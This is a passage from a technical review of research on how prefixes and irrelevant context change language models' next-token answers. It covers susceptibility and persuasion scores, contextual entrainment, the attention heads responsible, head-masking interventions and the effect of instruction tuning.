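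The researchers checked the susceptibility score against an older measure, the memorization ratio. This is the share of conflicting prefixes after which a model keeps its original answer, excluding cases where it gives a third answer. Questions with a high ratio should have low susceptibility. They found no simple correlation, but the highest susceptibility scores fell as the ratio rose. Typical scores also mostly fell for open questions, but they rose for closed questions, which may again be because the prefixes made the model surer of "Yes".

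The two measures shouldn't agree perfectly, because the memorization ratio, like accuracy, misses changes that leave the top answer in place. In *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prefix that lowers the top answer's probability from 95 to 51 per cent.

The fake entities provide more evidence, because a model should depend more on context when it knows nothing about the subject. Pythia-6.9B was significantly more susceptible on fake entities than on real ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with closed questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that occurred more often near the relevant answer in the training text, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Du and colleagues also used the persuasion score to test which kinds of prefix have the most influence,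 including whether naming the entity matters.

A reliable score should also stay about the same when the researchers draw a new sample of prefixes or rephrase the question. The scores varied very little across three samples. They also varied little between two phrasings of a closed question, but this is weaker evidence of reliability because closed questions have very low scores, which leaves little room for variation. For the pretrained models in Liu and colleagues, average susceptibility was between 0.03 and 0.13 nats for closed questions, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for open questions.

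Open questions gave less consistent scores. Du and colleagues had expected this, because "The capital of Slovenia is" can continue in many ways that don't name a city, while "Q: What is the capital of Slovenia? A:" asks for one. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its average susceptibility was 0.27 nats with the question-and-answer format and 1.05 nats with the unfinished sentence. Much of that difference probably comes from the format and has little to do with how easily context changes the model's answers.

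### A faster estimate of susceptibility

Hundreds of runs per question take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues devised an estimate that needs no prefixes. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Their method measures how much the answer distribution would change if the vectors of the bare question changed slightly.

The derivation starts by treating a prefix as a small change δ to the input vectors θ. For small changes, the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one is approximately

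½ δᵀ J δ

where J is the Fisher information matrix, a standard quantity in statistics that describes how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters. The researchers then assume that the changes caused by prefixes average out to zero, have the same variance in every direction and are uncorrelated. Under this assumption, the average divergence is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of J. They call this sum Fisher susceptibility, and it can be written as

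Σ P(*a* | *q*) × ‖gradient of log P(*a* | *q*) with respect to θ‖²

The gradient measures how fast an answer's log-probability changes as the input numbers change. To save time, the sum includes only the most probable next tokens.

If a model has only two possible answers and the single input θ is the difference between their logits, the Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the first answer. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.05 at *p* = 0.95, so the same small change in the logits causes about five times as much divergence when the model is undecided as when it is confident. In a real network, the divergence also depends on how strongly the input vectors affect the logits.

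The derivation is not fully rigorous. It treats a prefix as a slight alteration of the question's vectors, although a prefix adds new vectors and is usually not a small change. It also uses the bare question as the reference, unlike the original definition. Liu and colleagues admit that the assumption about the average and variance of the changes has no theoretical justification, and rely on experiments to show that the estimate works.

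With a Llama-3-8B model, the method took 20 minutes for the 48,800 questions, 30 times faster than the 10 hours needed to sample 128 prefixes per question. It is 70 times faster than sampling 256 prefixes.

The fast estimate's accuracy is more mixed. Liu and colleagues compared its ranking of the questions with the sampled estimate's, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical. Across the 14 models, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.78 on open questions and between 0.18 and 0.47 on closed ones. It was mostly higher when they combined the two types, partly because open questions score far above closed ones on both measures, and even a crude estimate would show that difference.

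Fisher susceptibility also failed to reproduce the difference between real and fake entities. It was about the same for both, while the sampled estimate was slightly but consistently lower for real ones. Liu and colleagues say this may be a limitation of their approximation.

The method is therefore most useful for roughly ranking many open questions. It gives each question a single number, regardless of the prefix, so it can't replace the sampled scores in a study that compares different kinds of prefix, such as stray words and false statements.

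### Adding a direction

A KL divergence measures how much a distribution changes but not which answer became more likely. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question on which a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. One prefix raises the probability of option A to 1, and another does the same for option B. The divergence of the new distribution from the original is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, in both cases. If both prefixes were meant to persuade the model of A, only the first succeeded.

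Their targeted persuasion score requires the researcher to name a target, usually a single answer. It is the distance from the target without the prefix minus the distance with it:

TPS = W(distribution without prefix, target) − W(distribution with prefix, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted amount of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into another. The researcher chooses the weight for moving probability from each answer to each other answer. A positive score means that the prefix brought the model closer to the target.

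The basic version sets the distance from every other answer to the target at 1. The score is then the target's probability with the prefix minus its probability without it, so it lies between −1 and 1. With A as the target, the prefixes in the example score 0.75 and −0.25.

Other cost functions give credit for moving closer to the target without reaching it. Nguyen and colleagues had models rate films from 0 to 9 and made the cost of moving between two ratings proportional to the distance between them. If a model puts all its probability on 3 without a review and on 7 with one, and the target is 9, its distance from the target falls from 6/9 to 2/9, which gives a score of 0.44. The basic version would give zero, because the probability of 9 didn't change. When answers are words, the cost can instead depend on how different their meanings are, as estimated by another model.

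In a first test, the researchers put false statements about official languages before 500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored each statement with the false answer as the target. Scores were generally higher when the model's answer changed to match the statement, but some statements scored high without changing the answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers placed one negative review among nine positive ones for each of 1,000 films and tried it in all ten positions. In all four sizes of Qwen2.5, the more sensitive targeted scores showed that the negative review had unusually strong influence in the first or last position, but the ratings the models gave showed no such pattern. Results for other model families were less uniform, and Gemma-7B did not show the effect.

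Averaging signed scores can hide large effects, because movements towards and away from the target cancel out. In another test, a model placed 785 sentences on social policy from British party manifestos on a scale from left to right. Adding detailed definitions of the terms moved its ratings towards the experts' by an average of only 0.011. But the variance was 0.095, a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the definitions substantially changed the ratings of many individual sentences. An average KL divergence would have shown this effect, since KL divergence can't be negative.

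The basic score also gives little weight to unlikely answers. When Munich rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the log-probability shift is 3.9 nats, but the basic targeted score is only 0.049. The KL divergence from the bare question is 0.15 nats if the other answers shrink in proportion. The most informative measure depends on the purpose. A sudden rise in the probability of an unlikely answer may reveal how the network uses context, but a user who gets one sampled answer will rarely notice a change of five percentage points.

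### Helpful changes and first tokens

None of these measures separates good influence from bad without further information. Suppose a model gives Berlin a probability of 0.80 and Munich 0.20. A true sentence that raises Berlin to 0.99 and a false one that lowers it to 0.53 both produce distributions with a divergence of 0.18 nats from the original. The targeted score has opposite signs for the two sentences, but only because the researcher has chosen Berlin or Munich as the target. A low susceptibility score is also ambiguous, since the model could be ignoring distractions or useful information.

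Some researchers deal with this by measuring correctness separately. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) adapts the susceptibility measure for language models that judge whether requests are safe. It adds a short explanation of an unfamiliar term to each request and counts how often the verdict changes. The explanation never alters the correct verdict, and the study also checks whether the changes improve performance. Indices of sensitivity to rewording, such as POSIX, avoid part of the problem because prompts that mean the same thing should get the same answer.

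The first-token approximation causes a different kind of error. "New York" and "New Delhi" can begin with the same token, so a prefix could change the answer from one to the other without changing the measured distribution. A prefix can also change the distribution by altering only the opening words of the same answer. Du and colleagues used next-token probabilities, which they describe as a possibly noisy signal, because sampling many complete answers would have taken too much computation. Nguyen and colleagues give a method for scoring longer answers but also used the next token in their experiments.

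In *DYNAMICQA*, a study of facts that change or that people dispute, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose a coherent persuasion score based on complete answers. They sample several answers with the context and several without it, then use a language model to group the answers in each set by meaning. For each group, they average the tested model's token probabilities into one distribution. The score is the average KL divergence between these distributions over all pairs of groups, one from each set.

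This should reduce the effect of differences in wording, but the score can be above zero even when the context changes nothing. Suppose a model sometimes answers Berlin and sometimes Munich, in the same proportions with and without the context. Each set of answers then has two groups, and the average includes the pairs that compare Berlin with Munich, which raises the score above zero. Models that are uncertain of an answer can therefore appear more open to persuasion than they are.

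## What irrelevant prefixes do to pretrained models

A prefix changes a pretrained model's answer most when it mentions the subject of the question. Du and colleagues used their persuasion scores to compare relevant and irrelevant prefixes in six sizes of Pythia. For a question about Slovenia's capital, they counted "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" as relevant and a similar statement about any other place as irrelevant. Depending on the model, relevant prefixes scored significantly higher for 95 to 100 per cent of relations with open questions and for 83 to 100 per cent with yes–no questions. The gap generally widened with model size.

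For open questions, naming the subject mattered more than the phrasing of the statement. Adding "definitely" made a statement more persuasive for most yes–no questions but for few open ones. In Pythia-6.9B, changing "is" to "is not" significantly changed a statement's score for 88 per cent of relations with yes–no questions and 74 per cent with open ones, making the statement more persuasive for some relations and less persuasive for others.

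Larger models also tend to show a bigger gap in susceptibility between fake and real entities. The 70-million-parameter model shows no significant gap, perhaps because it encodes so little information about the real entities.

Persuasion scores leave out any effect that all the prefixes share, so these results don't show that irrelevant prefixes are harmless. Detecting such an effect requires comparing the answers given after a prefix with the answers to the bare question.

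### Words in the prefix become more probable

Niu and colleagues made that comparison for 15 relations from LRE, a dataset of facts, with up to 100,000 combinations of prefix and question per relation. The prefixes were true statements about another entity, true statements on an unrelated topic, single random words, and false statements about another entity. For each prefix, they tracked the right answer and a "distractor", either the final word of the statement or the random word. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B, without and then with the prefix.

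| Prefix | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Right answer's logit | Right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about another entity | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.005 → 0.03 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| True, on another topic | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.00008 → 0.0025 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.0003 → 0.0035 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

The distractor's logit rose in every model and with every kind of prefix. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment, meaning that a token becomes more probable because it appeared earlier in the context.

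In the four pretrained models, unrelated statements and random words multiplied the distractor's average probability by 10 to 77. Statements about another entity multiplied it by about six or seven, but their distractors started with a much higher probability because they were the right type of answer.

Even after its probability rises tenfold, a random word has a probability of only about 0.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so it will rarely become the model's answer. A word that fits the question is more likely to cause a wrong answer. Niu and colleagues found that the single word "Asia" distracted Llama-3.1-8B when it had to complete "Greece is located on the continent of".

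False statements about another entity had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" should raise the probability that a model places Greece in Africa by more than "Japan is in Asia" raises the probability that it places Greece in Asia. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment is a mechanical effect whose strength depends on meaning.

They also argue that no linguistic or factual reason could plausibly explain why a random word becomes more probable. That claim seems too strong, because a word that has occurred once in a document is more likely than usual to occur again. A good predictor should therefore give "Promotion" a higher probability after seeing it. A tenfold rise may still be too much, but judging that would require knowing how often stray words recur in the training text.

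### The right answer's logit and its lead

Unrelated statements and random words lowered the right answer's average logit by 0.11 to 2.18 in all four pretrained models. Its average probability fell by at most 8 percentage points.

The fall in the logit overstates the fall in probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated statement lowered the logit by 1.23, but the average probability fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. If every other logit had stayed the same, it would have fallen to about 0.15. This arithmetic is approximate because the figures are averages over many questions, but the other tokens' logits must have fallen too.

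In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues measured the right answer's logit and its lead over the strongest competitor in five pretrained models. Their prefixes were short facts of an unrelated type and Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens, which they filtered to remove anything connected with the question.

| Model | Short fact: change in logit | Short fact: change in lead | Paragraph: change in logit | Paragraph: change in lead |
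|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

When the prefix was a short irrelevant fact, the right answer's logit fell in Llama and Mistral, but its lead over the competing answer fell by less than half as much. In Qwen, the lead grew. An irrelevant paragraph reduced the lead in all five models. When the lead falls by 1.20 logits, the odds of the right answer against its competitor are divided by 3.3. Kukreja and colleagues also varied the length of the prefix and found that the right answer's logit stopped falling at about 50 tokens. Moving the irrelevant text to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference.

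True statements about another entity usually help, because they make the task clearer. Niu and colleagues give the example "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which Llama-3.1-8B tends to complete with "love" or "football". After a sentence about Russia and Russian, its top answers are Spanish and related words. Across all the questions about countries' languages, such prefixes raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.23 to 0.56.

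Unrelated statements also raised it from 0.23 to 0.56 on these questions, while random words lowered it to 0.18. An unrelated fact may suggest that the text is a list of plain facts, in which "the language of love" would be out of place. A pretrained model is supposed to use this kind of evidence about a document.

Related statements can also lower the right answer's probability, as they did from 0.36 to 0.28 on questions about which continent a landmark is on. There are only a few continents, so the prefix often raises the probability of one of the main competing answers.

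### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues repeated the experiment on two families of pretrained models: seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion. They also used LRE, but their false statements contradict the fact in question, unlike those of Niu and colleagues. The table shows how much each kind of prefix raised the distractor's logit in the smallest and largest models.

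| Prefix | Cerebras-GPT, 111M | Cerebras-GPT, 13B | Exponent | Pythia, 410M | Pythia, 12B | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | 4.85 | 2.06 | −0.258 |
| True, about another entity | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | 4.78 | 3.69 | −0.089 |
| True, on another topic | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | 2.09 | 2.72 | +0.078 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | 1.68 | 2.78 | +0.156 |

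The exponents come from fitting a power law,

entrainment = *a* × *N*^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* is the exponent. In Cerebras-GPT, doubling the size of the model reduces entrainment by false statements by about 20 per cent and increases entrainment by random words by about 16 per cent. The confidence intervals exclude zero for all four kinds of prefix in both families, and the signs agree.

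The curves describe these models reasonably well, but they probably shouldn't be extended to larger ones. In Cerebras-GPT, most of the change occurs by 2.7 billion parameters. Entrainment by false statements is 2.46 at that size, 2.77 at 6.7 billion and 2.30 at 13 billion, and entrainment by random words is 1.76, 1.93 and 1.97 at the same sizes. In Pythia, though, entrainment by false statements kept falling up to 12 billion. Both families date from 2023, and their largest models are small by current standards.

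Putting a random word before the prompt changes that word's logit more in larger models, and in this sense they become worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens, as Kukreja and colleagues say. But larger models also start with a much bigger gap between the right answer and a random word, so they are less likely to choose the random word over the right answer. With the random word in place, the right answer still leads it by an average of 5.54 logits in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest. Taken at face value, these averages put the odds against the random word at about 250 to 1 and 3,800 to 1.

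After a false statement, the smallest model scores the false answer 5.53 logits higher than the right one, while the largest scores the right answer 1.03 logits higher. But the false statement still cuts the largest model's lead by about half, from 2.10 logits.

The right answer's logit hardly changed in this study. Irrelevant statements and random words changed it by between −0.28 and +0.40 in Cerebras-GPT and always raised it slightly in Pythia. An unrelated statement raised the logit by 0.38 in Pythia-6.9B, whereas *The Intrusion Pathway* reports that a short unrelated fact lowered it by 0.53 in a model of the same family and size. The choice of prefixes may explain the difference. In that later study, the researchers by default picked the most damaging short sentence from a pool for each question, and they note that the size of the damage depends on this selection. An average fall in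 the right answer's logit is therefore a less robust finding than the rise in the distractor's.

The results on false statements do not necessarily conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that the advantage of prefixes naming the entity grew with model size in the same Pythia family. Du and colleagues compared two kinds of prefix using whole answer distributions, and half of their entities were fake, so even larger models had no knowledge that could contradict statements about them. Kukreja and colleagues measured the logit of one wrong answer to questions about real facts. A larger model could be better at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant prefixes and still be harder to convince of a false capital.

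Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have both a stronger process for copying words from the context, whatever they mean, and a stronger process for suppressing words that conflict with what the model learned in training. A random word doesn't contradict anything, so only the copying process affects it. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not examine the networks' internals.

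### How an attention head copies a word

All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token in the text, and each layer adds to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on one position at a time and can add information associated with the word there. Attention heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary by comparing the vector at the final position with a direction for that token.

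At the final position, an attention head computes

output = Σ weight(*p*) × content(*p*)

where the sum runs over all positions *p* up to that point and the weights add up to 1. The content is a transformed version of the vector at position *p*. A head copies a word if it gives weight to the word's position and the content it reads there points in that word's direction. In "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", such a head adds some of the "Calculator" direction to the final vector, and the logit of "Calculator" rises.

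The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B when A occurs again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this effect. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B contains the information that A came before it. When A occurs again, the induction head attends to that position and copies B.

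Induction heads work even on sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on having memorised particular phrases. Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence that these heads are important in small models, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, identified induction heads in Llama-3-8B.

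Induction could explain why "The capital of France is Paris" raises the probability of Paris for the question about Germany, because "The capital of" and "is" occur in both sentences. But induction in its strict form can't explain why "Calculator." raises the probability of "Calculator", because no earlier text precedes the word to form a pattern. Niu and colleagues give this as one reason for treating entrainment as a separate phenomenon. Another is that induction is largely independent of meaning, while false statements cause more entrainment than true ones.

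In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tested how much copying remains when there is no repeated pattern to continue. They changed sequences of the form A B … A to C B … A, so that B stayed in the same place but no longer followed an earlier A. Ten copying heads per model kept between 7 and 26 per cent of their direct contribution to the logit of B, while typical induction heads kept at most 4 per cent. The researchers call this remaining copying "parroting". The same heads can both parrot and continue patterns, and even those selected for copying relied mostly on the pattern when there was one.

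They also confirmed that these heads respond to the identity of the word. When they replaced the content at one position with that of another word and kept the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the replacement. Some heads copy a mixture of several words, such as "Computers", "mathematical" and "simulations", weighted by attention. This mixture fitted the output of two to seven of the ten heads in each model better than a shuffled version did, but it accounts for only a small part of their output.

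### Finding the entrainment heads

To find out which heads cause entrainment, Niu and colleagues switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), which is too many to test every combination. Testing each head separately would miss effects that depend on several heads together.

They instead gave each head an on–off switch and used gradient descent to learn which heads to turn off. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so they replaced each switch with a smooth function when computing gradients. The training objective rewarded increasing the right answer's lead over the distractor and penalised switching off many heads. They trained on 80 per cent of the examples for each relation and reserved 10 per cent for the final test.

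For questions about capitals, the method selected 36 heads. The table shows their effect on the test examples.

| | No prefix, all heads on | Prefix, all heads on | Prefix, 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Right answer's lead | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's average rank | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

Switching off the 36 heads removed the whole rise in the distractor's logit and left the right answer with a bigger lead than it had without any prefix. The training objective rewarded a large lead, whatever its source, so some of the heads may have been chosen for reasons unrelated to entrainment.

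For the 15 relations, the method selected between 30 and 110 heads, or about 3 to 11 per cent of the total. When the researchers ran it five times on the capitals, any two sets shared between 32 and 55 per cent of their combined heads. Random selection would give 3 to 5 per cent, so the method's choices are not random, but several different sets seem to work. If some heads can substitute for others, no single set is the complete mechanism.

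Niu and colleagues report that removing the 36 heads has little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on simple arithmetic, spelling correction and translation tasks fell by at most 3 percentage points. But they counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the top three or top ten. When only the top answer counted, accuracy at naming the country a landmark is in fell from 72 to 54.5 per cent.

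They reject that standard as unstable because some questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green). This argument is less convincing for landmarks, since most are in a single country. Even by the top-ten standard, accuracy in naming a landmark's continent fell from 97 to 83 per cent.

They also concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, since each relation gave a different set, but their own results suggest that relations share a good deal. Switching off the heads found for capitals raised the right answer's lead on questions about countries' largest cities from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as switching off the heads found for largest cities. On questions about the inside colour of fruit, switching off the capital heads raised the lead from 0.97 to 4.59, while switching off the fruit heads raised it to 11.16.

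Zheng and Shi (2026) examined this overlap in Llama-3.1-8B in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using 19 kinds of relation grouped into four families. Each prefix was a true statement about another entity, and they kept only the cases in which it reduced the right answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test cases, in which the lead fell by 3.86 logits on average. To measure recovery, they switched off a set of heads and divided the lead regained by the lead lost to the prefix, so a value of 1 means full recovery.

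A set of 80 heads found on a mixture of all the relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for sets found on the tested relation. Heads that appeared in few of the separate searches had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.08. A set found on one relation still worked best on that relation, and somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that the searches find a shared group of heads and others that depend on the relation.

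As with the capitals, values above 1 mean that the intervention did more than undo the prefix's effect. Recovery also depends heavily on the number of heads. With 20 heads from the mixed search, it was only 0.21.

### Why the right answer itself loses support

Copying explains why "Computers" becomes more probable after "Computers are useful", and that increase alone lowers the probability of "Berlin". But copying doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" also falls. *The Intrusion Pathway* traces that drop through the network.

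In the middle and later layers, the MLPs add information associated with Germany to the vector at the word "Germany". The researchers found that an irrelevant prefix leaves this signal effectively unchanged, so the problem does not seem to start there. The MLPs also add information about the distracting subject, "Computers", to the vector at that word.

Kukreja and colleagues identified middle-layer heads that attend to the answer when the prefix states it. Between 19 and 27 per cent of these heads' attention went to a correct answer in a matching sentence, but only about 1 per cent went to unrelated text.

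The damage nevertheless passes through the middle layers. The researchers kept the prefix but, at the final position, replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the network with its output for the bare question. In every model except Qwen, this recovered between 41 and 90 per cent of the drop in the right answer's logit. Blocking the same heads from reading the prefix at the final position raised the logit by no more than 0.17. So most of the damage in these layers comes from indirect effects of the prefix.

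Kukreja and colleagues scored each attention head to find those involved in the loss. A head's score is its attention to the irrelevant prefix multiplied by the reduction in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, averaged over many examples. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the network.

Each head's output is a sum over positions, so the researchers could separate the prefix's contribution from that of other positions. The table shows how an unrelated short fact changed the combined direct contribution of 20 intrusion heads. This set excludes heads that are important for reading useful evidence.

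| Model | Right answer: total change | Right answer: from the prefix | Distractor: total change | Distractor: from the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

Attention to the prefix increases the heads' support for the distractor but barely reduces support for the right answer directly. The right answer loses support because the heads contribute less from the question itself. In GPT-2 XL, the main losses come from the subject ("Germany") and the words expressing the relation ("capital of"). In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the main loss comes from the final position, where earlier layers have already altered the vector.

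In GPT-2 XL and Qwen, the prefix may affect the answer partly by taking attention away from the question, since attention weights must add up to 1. The intrusion heads in these models moved about 9 percentage points of attention away from the relation words. In Llama, the prefix also gained 9 points, but nearly all of them came from the beginning-of-text token rather than from the question.

The heads' direct effect in Llama is also tiny, −0.06, compared with a fall of 1.45 in the right answer's logit. Their indirect effects are larger. When the researchers restored the top 20 heads' output to its value for the bare question, this reversed 24 per cent of the fall in Llama and 93 per cent in GPT-2 XL. Most of the fall in Llama therefore still hasn't been traced to individual heads.

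Intrusion heads are probably different from entrainment heads, even though both promote the distractor. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads is among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads for capitals. This is weak evidence by itself, because random selection would give an overlap of less than one head on average. The two kinds of head differ more clearly in location, since only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads are in the last third of the network.

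Intrusion heads also don't seem to depend on earlier heads copying the distractor to the final position. Removing the copied information from the signals that guide the intrusion heads' attention changed the right answer's log-probability by at most 0.005. Stopping the copying heads from attending to an irrelevant prefix also had little effect, changing the right answer's logit by about 0.01 or less in four models and by 0.105 in Pythia.

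### Masking intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues used these findings to make pretrained models less easily distracted without retraining them. They chose about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1 per cent of all its heads, and masked their attention from the final position to the context. The heads can still attend to the question. If a head gives the context a share *a* of its attention, the mask removes that part of its output and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *a*). For a head that gives the context 0.2 of its attention, everything else would be weighted 1.25 times as strongly.

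They selected the heads using simple factual questions, then tested them on harder tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Irrelevant text lowered accuracy, and the table shows how much of that loss the masks recovered.

| Task | Irrelevant text | About 10 heads | 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic problems) | extra quantities | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic problems) | one sentence | 58.5% | 27.8% |
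| HotpotQA (questions on two passages) | Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | research abstracts | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 30.5% |

On HotpotQA, eight unrelated paragraphs reduced Llama's accuracy from 68 to 18 per cent, and the mask raised it to 47. A 20-head version of the mask did worse on average, probably because it included heads that also attend to useful evidence. When the researchers repeated the selection on each of the harder tasks, at least nine of the ten heads were the same, so the choice doesn't depend much on the task.

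The results behind the 57 per cent average vary widely. The GSM-IC figure comes from only two models, Mistral at 46 per cent and Llama at 71. On PubMedQA, the figure falls from 63 to 45 per cent when the comparison includes only conditions with results for every intervention. With two irrelevant abstracts, the mask had no effect on three of the four models. Adding one irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, and the mask lowered it to 57.

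The mask does very little for simple factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the right answer's logit by 0.009 after a short irrelevant prefix and by 0.015 after a long one, while the prefixes had lowered it by well over 1. It's unclear why the mask helps so little with single facts when it produces large gains on longer tasks.

The masking method also doesn't distinguish useful context from irrelevant context. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant statement and one that gave the answer, masking the whole context using a related set of 20 heads lowered the right answer's log-probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The user therefore has to specify which part to mask, and someone who already knows which passage is irrelevant could delete it instead. The method requires access to the network's internals and a separate choice of heads for every model.

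A more drastic intervention replaces the whole vector at the final position, late in the network, with the vector from a run without the irrelevant text. It recovered 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. In Llama-3.1-8B the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, when the network has almost finished computing its answer, so nearly complete recovery is unsurprising. Kukreja and colleagues present it as a reference point for other interventions, since it requires running the model on the clean prompt first.

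## How instruction tuning changes the effect of unhelpful prefixes

When models write their answers freely, an unhelpful prefix lowers accuracy much less in instruction-tuned versions than in pretrained ones. Liu and Chu tested both versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They turned facts from LRE into 297 questions, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", and used string matching to check each response for the right answer.

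Each model answered the questions without a prefix and then with each of three prefixes. The first was a true statement about another entity ("Paris is part of France"), and the second was a false statement about the entity in the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). The third was the model's own response to the question without a prefix. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prefix | Gemma, pretrained | Gemma, tuned | Llama, pretrained | Llama, tuned | Mistral, pretrained | Mistral, tuned |
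|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| True, about another entity | 7.6 | 74.3 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 54.4 | 81.4 |
| False, about the same entity | 29.3 | 69.0 | 22.4 | 55.3 | 38.1 | 64.6 |
| Model's own response | 57.6 | 53.2 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 69.0 | 82.8 |
| Average loss | 25.5 | 15.3 | 31.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

After tuning, the average loss was 40 per cent smaller in Gemma and about 70 per cent in Llama and Mistral. These averages understate the change for unhelpful prefixes because they also include false statements and the models' own responses. After a true statement about another entity, pretrained Gemma, Llama and Mistral lost 49, 35 and 13 points. Tuned Gemma and Llama lost six or seven, and tuned Mistral gained less than one, a gain that could easily be chance with 297 questions. The comparison is fairest for Llama, whose two versions did equally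 well without a prefix.

### The push towards seen text remains

Instruction tuning barely changed the entrainment that Liu and Chu measured for sentences from the prefix. Entrainment went from 2.42 nats per token in pretrained Gemma to 2.32 in the tuned version, from 2.11 to 2.14 in Llama, and from 1.67 to 1.48 in Mistral. A rise of 2.1 nats makes a token about eight times as probable.

The two results are compatible because entrainment measures how much more probable a prefix makes a continuation, while the output also depends on how probable the continuation was before the prefix. Suppose a prefix raises the log-probability of a wrong word by 2.1 nats in both versions of a model, and the probabilities of all other words fall in proportion. The wrong word will still be less probable in the version where it started out less probable.

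| Version | Wrong word | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.05 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| Tuned | 0.002 → 0.016 | 0.90 → 0.89 |

In the pretrained model, the wrong word becomes more likely than the right answer, while the tuned model still answers correctly. So tuning can protect accuracy by making the right answer more likely relative to the alternatives, even if the model copies from the prefix as strongly as before.

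Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the next-token logits of the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how each prefix changed the logits, and how it changed the right answer's probability in the tuned version.

| Prefix | Distractor's logit, pretrained | Distractor's logit, tuned | Right answer's logit, pretrained | Right answer's logit, tuned | Right answer's probability, tuned |
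|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about another entity | +4.08 | +3.43 | +0.75 | +1.88 | 0.27 → 0.43 |
| True, on another topic | +4.92 | +4.58 | −1.23 | +0.11 | 0.27 → 0.34 |
| Random word | +4.01 | +4.33 | −1.17 | −0.95 | 0.27 → 0.24 |

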